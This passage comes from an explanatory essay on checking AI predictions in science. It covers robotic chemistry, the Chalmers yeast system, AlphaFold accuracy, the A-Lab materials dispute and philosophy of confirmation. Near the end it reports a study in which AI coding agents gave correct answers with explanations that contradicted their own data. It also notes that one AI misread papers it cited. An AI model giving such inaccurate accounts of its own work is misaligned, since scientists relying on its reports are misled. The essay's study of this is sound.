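Maria then planned 384 experiments, human chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots carried it out. Almost none of the experiments removed the nitrogen atom. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly all of the experiments were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed beforehand. One experiment worked, and it did not combine those two ingredients.

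The chemists ran some checks by hand, and the AI planned a second round with a replacement ingredient and other changes, in which 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final round, six of seven reactions gave the intended product in a single container. The team then published a preprint, which also reports that the AI misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. Inc. Russia reports that the project made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

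IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese account based on TechCrunch's reporting, says that Maria planned the 384 experiments in 30 minutes on 12 October. The robots started two days later and the analysis was ready six days after that, so a faster AI planner could have saved at most half an hour of the eight days.

The number of reactions was not the main limit either, since 384 reactions take about five hours at a rate of 12,000 a week. A laboratory can run many tests each week and still need a week to answer any one question, because the samples have to wait for preparation, reaction, measurement and analysis. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told TechCrunch that automating one part of a laboratory creates new bottlenecks in the parts around it. His company tried to avoid this by designing the laboratory and the AI together.

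Finding the cause of the failure also required human chemists. This is probably the hardest part to automate, since it means looking for a problem that the plan didn't cover. Still, the chemists recovered from a nearly complete failure and finished the whole project in a month.

#### The Chalmers yeast laboratory

The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a system that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built to propose hypotheses about brewer's yeast and test them with robots. The team assembled about 60,000 known relationships between yeast's genes, chemistry and behaviour, and a program searched them for logical rules. Combining the rules with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then designed experiments and translated them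 into instructions for the robots.

The researchers chose hypotheses about five of the 16 amino acids to test. They didn't choose them at random, so the results can't give an error rate for all 1,933 hypotheses. Some predictions failed, such as the prediction that arginine would rescue yeast from lithium. Others were partly right. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to a chemical called spermine, but it did not build up inside the cells as expected, so the proposed mechanism was probably wrong.

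One failure led to a discovery. The system had predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the results did not support the mechanism it proposed. When the researchers gave the system the new measurements, it suggested another substance, aminoadipate. In a new experiment, yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per litre. This second experiment was essential because the idea came from the first measurements, so they could not fairly test it.

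The Chalmers system also saves money by reusing old results. It once proposed that proline would help yeast resist formic acid, but its database already contained relevant measurements because an earlier experiment had used proline as a control. The measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave another laboratory run a lower priority. A stored result can refute a prediction without the expense of a new experiment. It is less convincing as confirmation because the AI may have used the same data to make the prediction.

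People still had to carry plates between machines and restock supplies, and they decided which questions the system could investigate. Robots can't make yeast grow faster. Automation mainly reduces the labour for each additional test of a familiar kind. Someone still has to develop each new kind of test, and a clinical trial still needs patients and time.

### Cheap substitutes for the decisive experiment

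If the decisive experiment is too expensive, a laboratory can check the prediction with a simulation, a second AI model or an easier measurement, though any of these may contain the same errors as the original prediction.

GNoME shows how this can happen with a simulation. Its developers trained it on data largely from quantum-mechanical calculations, and they used the same kind of calculation to decide whether its materials were stable. This is a good test of whether GNoME can reproduce the calculations, but it can't reveal when they are wrong about a material or show that anyone can make it. A-Lab reported making 41 of its 58 compounds, while IT之家 gives the figures as 36 of 57.

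Some newer simulations are themselves AI predictions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "virtual cell" models, which developers hope will predict how cells respond to drugs without laboratory work. If one of these models learned from the same cell data as the AI it is supposed to check, the two may share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an experiment.

#### What a second model's approval is worth

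The rule for when a test is worth its cost can show how much shared errors matter. In the earlier example of the $5 million enzyme, suppose the AI has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a second model costs $100 to run and never objects to a correct prediction.

If the second model catches 80% of the first model's errors, its approval lowers the chance of error from 2% to about 0.4%. That is below the 1.25% threshold, so the company can skip the $50,000 experiment. If the second model makes most of the same errors and catches only 20% of the first model's, its approval lowers the chance only to 1.6%, which is above the threshold, so the company should still run the experiment.

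Running the second model is worth the $100 in either case, because even a 20% catch rate prevents an expected loss of $20,000. But it would be a mistake to treat a pass from the second model as a replacement for the experiment without knowing its catch rate.

To measure the second model's catch rate, the laboratory needs a list of the first model's known errors. If there are 20 and the second model repeats 16, it has caught four, or 20%. Overall accuracy is no substitute for this test, because a model that is right 98% of the time could make exactly the same mistakes as the first and catch none of them. The AI agents that Tu and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the measurements, so a low catch rate would not be surprising.

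Human reviewers too can make the same errors as an AI. The chemists who adjusted Maria's plan for the 384 experiments missed an incompatibility that the AI had also missed.

#### Easier measurements

A surrogate measurement stands in for the one people care about. Reactions in tiny wells are a surrogate for reactions in a flask, and cells are a surrogate for patients.

In June 2026 OpenAI and Molecule.one reported using GPT-5.4 and Maria to improve a reaction that drug chemists use to attach ring-shaped groups to molecules. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in small wells, and the average yield (the share of the possible product that a reaction produces) rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand at a larger scale with 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield improved for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight of them, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one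 report a near-autonomous AI chemist*.

Byrski warned that yields in such small volumes tend to be lower than in larger ones. That may not matter much here, because a surrogate can be good for comparing candidates even if it gives the wrong value for each of them. The chemists wanted to know whether the old or new version of the reaction was better, and both ran in small wells. The difference would matter a great deal if the AI had predicted a yield above 40%.

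A more serious problem arises if the AI learned from the surrogate. Suppose an AI trained on tests in isolated cells predicts that a compound is harmless, but the liver turns the compound into a poison. A new test in the same type of cell will support the prediction, because neither the test nor the training data involves a liver. Repeating the test could make the laboratory more confident in the wrong answer.

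Judging by the 14 reactions run by hand, a laboratory could sensibly use the surrogate test for most predictions and the decisive experiment for a random few, including some that failed the surrogate test. If the two methods often give different results, it should spend more of its budget on the decisive experiment.

### Testing many predictions at once

One experiment can sometimes check several predictions. At the end of each yeast experiment, the Chalmers team used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to measure many of the chemicals in the cells at once. If the AI has predicted how 30 of those chemicals will change, a single sample can test all 30 predictions. But a contaminated sample can spoil all 30 results, so the laboratory should repeat the experiment with separately grown cultures.

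The 384 Google and Molecule.one experiments had a similar weakness. Nearly all contained the same two incompatible ingredients, so they provided much less information than 384 unrelated experiments would have. A small trial run might have revealed the failure using less material, but it would probably have taken almost as many days. Replacing one of the two ingredients in a quarter of the wells would have been better, because the first round could then have shown which wells worked and pointed to the cause.

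Mixing compounds that the AI predicts will do nothing can save much more. If a mixture of k compounds does have an effect, the laboratory tests each of them separately. With an error rate of p, the average number of tests per prediction is

1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k

The first term is each compound's share of the mixture test, and the rest is the chance that the mixture fails and the compound needs its own test. If 1% of the predictions are wrong and the laboratory mixes ten compounds at a time, the sum is about 0.2 tests per compound. The laboratory can therefore find out which of the 10,000 predictions are wrong with about 2,000 tests.

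Mixing compounds saves more tests when errors are rarer. With mixtures of 100 compounds, a laboratory can find a single error among 10,000 predictions in 200 tests, compared with 9,500 by random sampling. The first 100 tests find the mixture that contains the error, and another 100 identify the compound. At an error rate of 10%, the best mixtures contain four compounds and the laboratory still needs about 5,900 tests; above about 30%, mixing saves nothing.

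These figures hold only if the test can still detect an active compound in a mixture. The laboratory can check this by adding a known active compound to a few of the mixtures. Mixing can't confirm predictions that compounds will have an effect. If the AI predicts that all ten compounds will kill a bacterium and the mixture kills it, nine of the predictions could still be wrong.

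## Reading the result when experiment and prediction agree or disagree

Experiments can give wrong answers, a possibility the calculations so far have mostly left out. The people who interpret the results also sometimes rely on the prediction they are testing. A laboratory therefore has to decide how much a disagreement should count against the AI and how much an agreement should count in its favour.

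### How well AlphaFold's predictions fit the data

Researchers usually check a predicted protein structure by comparing it with the one in the Protein Data Bank. If the two differ, someone can always argue that the deposited structure is the wrong one, because it is partly an interpretation. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues addressed this objection in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023). They calculated density maps for 102 proteins from the diffraction data, without using the deposited models. They then measured how well each prediction and each deposited model fitted the map, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect fit.

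The predictions averaged 0.56 and the deposited models 0.86. Any bias in the maps favoured AlphaFold, because the team calculated the maps starting from AlphaFold's predictions. So it's hard to blame the gap on mistakes in the deposited models. Some predictions were slightly bent, or had two parts of the protein at the wrong angle to each other. Correcting these distortions raised the average to 0.67, but most of the gap remained.

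The team also looked at the side groups, or side chains. Where AlphaFold was at least moderately confident, 20% of its side chains had a clearly different shape from those in the deposited model. The data ruled out AlphaFold's version for a third of these, or 7% of the total. The true error rate is probably between 7% and 20%, because the maps weren't always clear enough to decide. AlphaFold did no better on the parts biologists care about most. Papers on these proteins mentioned 733 amino acids individually, and AlphaFold's side chain was clearly wrong for 53 of them, also 7%.

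The backbone errors depended strongly on AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT. The distances below are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

| Comparison with the deposited structure | Median difference | Positions off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
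| Prediction, pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in a different crystal form | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence scores were informative, but a very high score didn't guarantee accuracy. Whether an error matters depends on what the structure is for. An error of 1 Å makes little difference to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins whose shapes differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it could mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket.

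These proteins were also unusually favourable to AlphaFold. It gave 86% of their amino acids a confidence score above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. The two lowest confidence bands each contained only about 2% of the amino acids, so the error rates for those bands are less certain.

### Experiments have errors of their own

The table includes the last row because two experiments on the same protein don't give identical structures. Proteins are flexible, and their neighbours in a crystal push them into slightly different shapes depending on the packing. To measure this effect, Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair showing the same protein in two different crystal forms.

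Averaged over the whole chain, the typical pair of crystal structures differed by 0.6 Å, while a prediction typically differed from the deposited structure by 1.0 Å. (The table's 0.3 Å is lower because it is the median for single positions, which a few large differences don't affect.) In the crystal pairs, 6% of side chains had different shapes and 2% were clearly incompatible with the other crystal's data. For AlphaFold, the figures were 20% and 7%. Differences between crystals were therefore too small to fully explain AlphaFold's errors.

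The crystal pairs also show how strict a test can be. If a laboratory accepted a prediction only if it was within 0.6 Å of the crystal structure, the structure from a second crystal of the same protein would fail about half the time.

If the errors of the AI and the experiment are independent, their squares add:

(observed difference)² = (AI's error)² + (experiment's error)²

If two crystals of a protein differ by 0.6 Å, each is about 0.4 Å from the protein's typical shape (0.6 divided by √2). If an AI's prediction differs from the crystal structure by 1.0 Å, the AI's error is then about 0.9 Å. This estimate is rough, because the figures are medians and a few errors are very large. A perfect AI would still differ from the crystal structure by about 0.42 Å, and an AI with an error of 0.2 Å by about 0.47 Å, so a laboratory would need a great many proteins to tell them apart.

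Structure prediction may already be close to this limit for the easier proteins. Over the last three completed rounds of CASP, the blind test described earlier, the share of single-protein targets whose best model came within 1 Å of the experiment did not increase. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, consider this consistent with the models having reached the limit of experimental accuracy. The scores would look the same if the methods had just stopped improving, so more precise experiments would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

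#### What later comparisons show

The 102 predictions came from AlphaFold 2, which AlphaFold 3 has since replaced for many purposes. Comparisons with new structures suggest that AlphaFold 3 still predicts overall shapes better than details. In *Caveat emptor* (2026), AlphaFold 3's models of nearly identical proteins were within 0.36 to 0.63 Å of 13 crystal structures, which is about as close as two crystal structures of the same protein usually are to each other. But the predicted DNA attached to those proteins was off by 3 Å on average.

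*Two folds, many faces* (2026) reports a similar result for a protein from a rice fungus bound to one from rice. The AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 models were 0.51 and 0.61 Å from the crystal structure, but they included only eight and nine of the 12 bonds that hold the two proteins together. AlphaFold 3 is clearly better in some cases. In *Discovery of three novel neutralizing antibody epitopes on the human astrovirus capsid* (2025), it put an antibody in the right place on a virus protein when AlphaFold 2 did not. These comparisons each cover only one or a few kinds of protein, so they can't replace the error rates from the 2023 study.

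### Who is wrong when they disagree

Consider a very accurate AI that gets only 2% of its predictions wrong. The experiment contradicts 90% of the wrong predictions, but it also contradicts 5% of the right ones, because samples get contaminated and people mislabel tubes. If the laboratory could test 10,000 predictions, it would expect these results:

| | Experiment contradicts it | Experiment agrees | Total |
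|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction is wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Prediction is right | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The AI is wrong in only 180 of the 670 contradictions, or 27%. The experiment is wrong in the other 490. It rarely contradicts a correct prediction, but there are so many correct predictions that even a low error rate produces most of the contradictions.

If the laboratory repeats all 670 tests and the new errors are independent of the old ones, the repeats will again contradict 162 of the 180 wrong predictions but only about 25 of the 490 right ones. The AI is wrong in 87% of the cases that fail twice, compared with 27% of those that failed once. Each independent contradiction multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by 0.90/0.05, or 18.

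The same experiment means different things for different AIs:

| Share of the AI's predictions that are wrong | Chance that the AI is wrong after one contradiction | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |

If the AI's error rate is below about 5%, a single contradiction in this experiment is more likely to come from an experimental error than from a wrong prediction. As AI systems improve, laboratory mistakes will account for a larger share of their apparent failures.

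This also affects how to read a sample of tests. Even a perfect AI would fail about three of 60 tests, and it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all of them (0.95 to the power of 60). A laboratory that required a clean run would reject it. To estimate the AI's true error rate, the laboratory has to correct for the experiment's mistakes:

true error rate = (observed rate of contradictions − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

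In the example, 6.7% of the tests are contradictions, which gives a true error rate of 2%. With only 60 tests the correction isn't much help, because the laboratory would expect about four contradictions from this AI and three from a perfect one. It would learn more by making the experiment more reliable or repeating the tests that failed.

#### Different experiments deserve different amounts of trust

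The 5% in the example is invented, and the real figure varies with the method. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review from Google DeepMind, describes a comparison of 904 human proteins whose structures researchers had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which studies proteins in solution instead of in crystals. AlphaFold's model fitted the NMR measurements significantly better than the deposited structures did in 30% of cases, and significantly worse in 2%.

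The density-map study found the opposite for crystals. Where AlphaFold's prediction and the deposited model differed, the deposited model fitted the data much better. So disagreement with a good crystal structure is much stronger evidence against AlphaFold's prediction than disagreement with an NMR structure.

No method is reliable enough to assume it's right in every case. Kovalevskiy and colleagues mention an electron microscopy structure in which the experimenters seem to have shifted the amino acids in part of the protein chain along from their true positions. A model rebuilt with help from AlphaFold agreed well with the microscope's density map. The researchers needed to see the map because comparing the two finished models would have shown only that they differed.

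#### Explaining every failure away

The AI is wrong in 27% of the 670 contradictions, so its supporters have a respectable reason to dismiss any one of them. If the laboratory dismissed them all, it would be right 73% of the time, but it would also discard all 180 of the errors it had found. The AI would then have a perfect track record, but a much worse AI would also have one under the same policy.

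The mistake also gets worse with time. A perfect record seems to justify a lower estimate of the AI's error rate, which makes the next contradiction even easier to dismiss. The laboratory can avoid this cycle only if its 2% figure comes from tests in which failures were properly investigated.

### Rules for repeating an experiment

It is reasonable to repeat an experiment after a surprising result, but the laboratory should decide how to do so before it sees any results. A workable set of rules might be:

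1. Decide whether each run is valid before comparing it with the prediction. For example, discard a run if its control sample gives the wrong answer.
2. Repeat every contradiction with fresh material, preferably using different people or a different method.
3. Repeat a random share of the agreements as well.
4. Fix the number of repeats and how to combine them, such as taking the majority of three runs.
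5. Publish every run, including the first result for each prediction.

Fresh material matters because the 87% figure assumes independent errors. If the protein in the freezer is the wrong one, every test on it will give the wrong answer. Suppose a correct prediction that fails one test has a 50% chance of failing the next for the same reason. A second contradiction then raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 27% to only 40%, not 87%.

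The fixed number of repeats stops the laboratory from continuing until it gets the answer it wants. A wrong prediction has a 10% chance of passing each test, so it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. If it failed four times and then passed, a report that described the first four runs as "optimisation" would make the prediction look successful.

Without the third rule, the laboratory would find correct predictions that had failed by accident but never the 20 wrong ones that had passed. These are only 0.2% of the agreements, so the laboratory probably won't find any by repeating a few agreements. Repeating some agreements is much more important when the test is less reliable or the AI is wrong more often.

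If tests are cheap, the laboratory can use the majority result of three runs for every prediction. If errors are independent between runs, this reduces the share of correct predictions that fail from 5% to 0.7%, and the share of wrong ones that pass from 10% to 2.8%. This takes just over two runs per prediction on average, since the third is needed only when the first two disagree.

Sometimes a failure has a good explanation that the rules didn't anticipate, such as too much salt in the solution, and a scientist thinks of it afterward. That explanation is a new prediction, and the laboratory can test it by running the experiment again with the right amount of salt. Until it does, the original result should stay on the record as a failure.

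### When agreement is misleading

An experiment can agree with a wrong prediction because someone used the prediction to interpret the data. In crystallography, this can happen through molecular replacement, which estimates the missing phases from a similar structure or an AlphaFold prediction.

Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, tested this approach on 215 difficult proteins, including the 102 in the density-map study. The original experimenters had made special measurements to find the phases, which people usually do when they expect molecular replacement to fail. The team ignored that phase information and started from AlphaFold's predictions instead. Its software found a placement for the prediction in the crystal in 208 cases, but only 187 of those placements (87% of all 215 cases) led to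 a map that resembled the one from the deposited structure.

In the other 21 cases, the software still produced a map and a model, so getting a structure from a prediction is not enough to show that either is correct. If AlphaFold puts a side chain in the wrong place, phases calculated from its prediction can produce faint density there, which a crystallographer may take as confirmation. The final model will then agree with the prediction partly because the mistake was carried over from it.

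#### Checking against the raw data

Crystallographers routinely guard against this by setting aside a small random share of the measured spots before building the model, then calculating how well the finished model predicts them. The result is the free R-value, and lower is better. Its median was 0.30 in the 187 successful cases. Most of the failures had a free R-value above 0.5, a poor score for how well the prediction fitted into the crystal, or both. A laboratory can therefore detect most failures of this kind without knowing the true structure.

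The free R-value measures the whole model, so one wrong side chain hardly changes it. To check a particular detail, crystallographers can remove it from the model, recalculate the map, and see whether the density comes back. The 102 density maps are encouraging because AlphaFold's wrong side chains didn't fit them, even though these maps also started from AlphaFold's predictions. With good data and careful rebuilding, the measurements can reveal errors in the prediction used to make the map.

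Testing a prediction is much harder when the experimental data have low resolution. Researchers worked out most of the nuclear pore complex, a huge gateway into the cell's nucleus, by fitting AlphaFold models into microscope maps with a resolution of 12 to 23 Å. Maps like these can show where each protein sits but not its side chains, so the fine detail comes from the predictions. Anyone who later used those side chains to test AlphaFold would be comparing its predictions with its own earlier predictions.

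By January 2023, the Protein Data Bank had about 850 entries associated with papers that used AlphaFold, according to Kovalevskiy and colleagues. Someone choosing structures for a test should check how the experimenters interpreted their data, and prefer structures they solved without a prediction.

Another option is to use a completely different measurement. In cross-linking, chemists join amino acids that are close together inside a cell and then identify the joined pairs. In one such study of proteins that had no experimental structure, 92% of the links within a protein were consistent with AlphaFold's high-confidence models, compared with 89% to 99% for experimental structures. This test is coarse because a link only shows that two amino acids were near each other, but the links can be found without using AlphaFold.

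### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

A-Lab, the Berkeley robotic laboratory, tried to make 58 compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. Its claim to have made 41 of them started a dispute that lasted more than two years. As a result, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the title of their paper, now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

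A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. A powder contains many tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so it produces a row of peaks, which contains much less information than the spots from a single crystal. A-Lab had no reported measurements of the target compounds, so the team simulated the peaks that each predicted structure should produce. Machine-learning models then searched the measured pattern for the target, and another program adjusted the structure to improve the fit. A-Lab counted a synthesis as successful if the target made up more than half of the product.

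#### The critics' reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis online soon after publication, and then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full reanalysis. In Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they and their co-authors concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

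| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The structure fitted the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| The product was probably a known, disordered version of the target | 24 |
| Other scientists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem is that the predicted structures put each element in its own set of positions, while in many real materials two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The ordered and disordered versions can have almost the same diffraction pattern, especially if the two metals scatter X-rays similarly. One of A-Lab's targets, for example, was an ordered version of a known compound of lead, tin and antimony.

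In other cases the two versions are easy to tell apart. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, because its magnesium and nickel atoms are in a regular order, but the measured pattern didn't have that peak. The A-Lab team fitted the data with a disordered structure instead and counted the compound as a success. Leeman and colleagues identified it as a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years.

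Critics argue that A-Lab looked for evidence that its target material was present, but did not properly check whether known materials could explain the X-ray diffraction pattern equally well. A test supports the prediction of a new material only if its result would be unlikely for a sample containing only known materials.

#### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes the new data as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. Such evidence would not settle the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions can have the same ingredients.

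Nature published a formal correction in January 2026 (date from Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 successes; the other four were inconclusive.

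Dairaghi describes the fall from 41 to 36 as a 12% misidentification rate, which is a little unfair to A-Lab. The team found that powder diffraction couldn't distinguish the four inconclusive compounds from known materials, not that the compounds were absent. The fifth was a case of leakage.

The corrected total of 36 and the critics' total of zero differ partly because they address different questions. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The critics asked whether A-Lab had made anything new to science, and the correction no longer claims that it did. Some disagreement remains about the diffraction patterns. The team says each of the 36 fits properly only if the target is included, whereas the critics fitted several of the patterns with known compounds.

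The definition of success is the most important part of the dispute for judging the computer predictions. A disordered product is useful evidence that A-Lab can make something close to the target, but it doesn't confirm the ordered structure that the computer predicted. A laboratory testing that structure should decide in advance to count disordered products as misses, or at least to count them separately.

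The same problem has come up with MatterGen, a newer system from Microsoft. The model predicted a new compound, TaCr₂O₆, which chemists then made in a disordered form. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, warns that such tools often misclassify known disordered materials as new ordered ones. The A-Lab group has since published a new method for automated diffraction analysis. Dairaghi reports that it will send ambiguous results to a human expert.

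## Whether correct predictions show correct reasoning

Suppose the laboratory has tested sixty randomly chosen predictions, repeated every surprising result, and found that the AI is nearly always right. People then often draw two further conclusions:

1. The predictions came true, so the reasoning behind them is sound.
2. The reasoning is sound, so the AI will also be right about things outside the tested list.

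The random sample already indicates how accurate the rest of the list is likely to be, so the laboratory needs conclusions about the AI's reasoning only if it wants to rely on the AI for other predictions, such as those about a new type of molecule.

Here, reasoning is sound if it depends on the factors that produce the result in nature. The alternative is a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the tested conditions for some other reason.

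### Why success seems to show sound reasoning

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. This "no-miracles argument" is most convincing when the successful prediction was surprising. In 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson pointed out that, if Augustin Fresnel was right that light is a wave, the shadow of a round object should have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought this was absurd and meant it as an objection. François Arago then did the experiment and found the spot.

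Deborah Mayo, another philosopher, made the idea more precise. In her account, a test of a claim is severe if the claim would probably fail it if the claim were false. Arago's experiment was severe because the rival theory, that light consists of particles, gave no reason to expect a bright spot.

How severe a test is depends on which alternative explanation it is meant to rule out. An AI that predicts sixty protein structures correctly is almost certainly not guessing, but it may have used a shortcut that gives the same sixty answers.

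Suppose the laboratory initially gives a 20% chance that the AI reasons soundly, a 30% chance that it uses a good shortcut, and a 50% chance that it predicts poorly. The AI would pass 95% of ordinary tests if it reasons soundly or uses the shortcut, and half of them if it predicts poorly. In new conditions, it would still pass 95% of tests if it reasons soundly, but only 10% if it uses the shortcut.

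| Evidence so far | Sound reasoning | Shortcut | Poor predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 20 ordinary tests, all passed | 40% | 60% | about 0% |
| 1,000 more ordinary tests, 95% passed | 40% | 60% | about 0% |
| One pass in new conditions | 86% | 14% | about 0% |
| Two passes in new conditions | 98% | 2% | about 0% |

Ordinary tests quickly rule out an AI that predicts poorly, but more of them won't show whether an AI that predicts well is reasoning correctly. A single test in conditions where correct and flawed reasoning would lead to different predictions is more useful than a thousand more ordinary tests.

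### False theories that predicted well

The main objection to the no-miracles argument is that false theories have made impressive predictions. Fresnel thought that light waves travelled through the ether, an elastic substance that filled all of space. Physicists later concluded that there is no ether, so the bright spot had confirmed a theory that was partly wrong. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed many other successful theories that scientists have since abandoned, including the theory that heat is a fluid.

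Defenders of the argument usually reply that a success supports only the parts of a theory that the prediction needed. Poisson's calculation needed waves that add up and cancel out, which physicists still accept, but it didn't need the ether. This is a good reply for theories that people can read, but if nobody can follow an AI's reasoning, nobody can tell which parts of it the successful predictions needed.

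#### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, assumed that the law was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the drift. He sent the position to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of it on 23 September 1846. The planets all lie close to one line around the sky, so a random guess along that line would have come this close only about once in 180 attempts.

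Le Verrier was much less accurate about everything except the position:

| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Time to complete an orbit | 217 years | 165 years |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | about 36 | 17 |

Le Verrier started from a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets, which Neptune turned out to break. He calculated a planet that was too heavy and too far away, but these errors partly cancelled because a heavier planet further away can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a lighter one nearby. Galle's observation therefore confirmed that there was a planet and where it was in 1846. The same calculation would have given the wrong position a few decades later.

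In 1859 Le Verrier applied his method to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and he found that it was moving 38 arcseconds per century faster than the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Later astronomers raised the figure to 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the Sun than Mercury. A country doctor then reported seeing a dark dot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him and calculated that the planet, soon named Vulcan, went round the Sun in about 20 days. Astronomers looked for it for decades, including during eclipses, but it doesn't exist.

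Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in November 1915, using general relativity, his new theory of gravity. In this theory, the closest point of a planet's orbit moves forward on each trip round the Sun by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is the planet's average distance from the Sun and e is its eccentricity. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

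For Uranus, the same formula gives about 0.002 arcseconds per century, far too little for anyone in 1846 to detect. The discovery of Neptune was therefore a severe test of whether there was another planet, but it couldn't distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's. The two theories differ measurably close to the Sun, where Newton's theory fails.

Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan was reasonable, because an unseen planet had been the right explanation once before and other astronomers could check his prediction. It would have been a mistake to skip that check because he had been right about Neptune.

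### Eulig's study of coding agents

Researchers can change the conditions in a simulation and see whether an AI's explanation still works. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, did this with 28 runs of AI coding agents, which write and run their own programs. Each agent could use a simulation of a light detector buried in glacial ice, and had to find out whether the arrival times of light at the detector are enough to tell muons (heavier relatives of electrons) from electrons.

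A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light in a cone. A burst of photons from one short part of its track reaches the detector almost together, and a few more arrive later. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second). The share of photons that arrive within 1 ns of the first is therefore one good way to tell the two apart. For particles passing 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

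Eulig looked for runs in which the data the agent presented supported its result, but its explanation contradicted that data or claimed more than the data could support. He calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

| What the agent received | Model | Runs | Correct answer, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 3 |
| The question and a five-step procedure | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0 |
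| The question and the good measurement | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0 |
| The question and a partly false hint | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 1 |
| One run with each of the four prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 2 |
| One run with each of the four prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 |

That makes four of the 20 Claude runs and three of the eight Gemini runs.

#### How the wrong mechanism worked

The three agents that went wrong when given only the question all made the same mistake. They correctly guessed that early light matters, but they measured the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres this share separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper initial burst.

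Their own data showed that the muon has the sharper burst. Their measurement worked because an electron event at 10 metres produces about eight times as many photons as a muon event. With so many photons, a few usually arrive very late and stretch the event's duration, so its first quarter lasts longer and includes nearly all of the light. At 25 metres, both particles produce only about four photons, and the average share of light in the first quarter was 0.51 for both. In a larger set of simulated events, the order reversed, with 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons.

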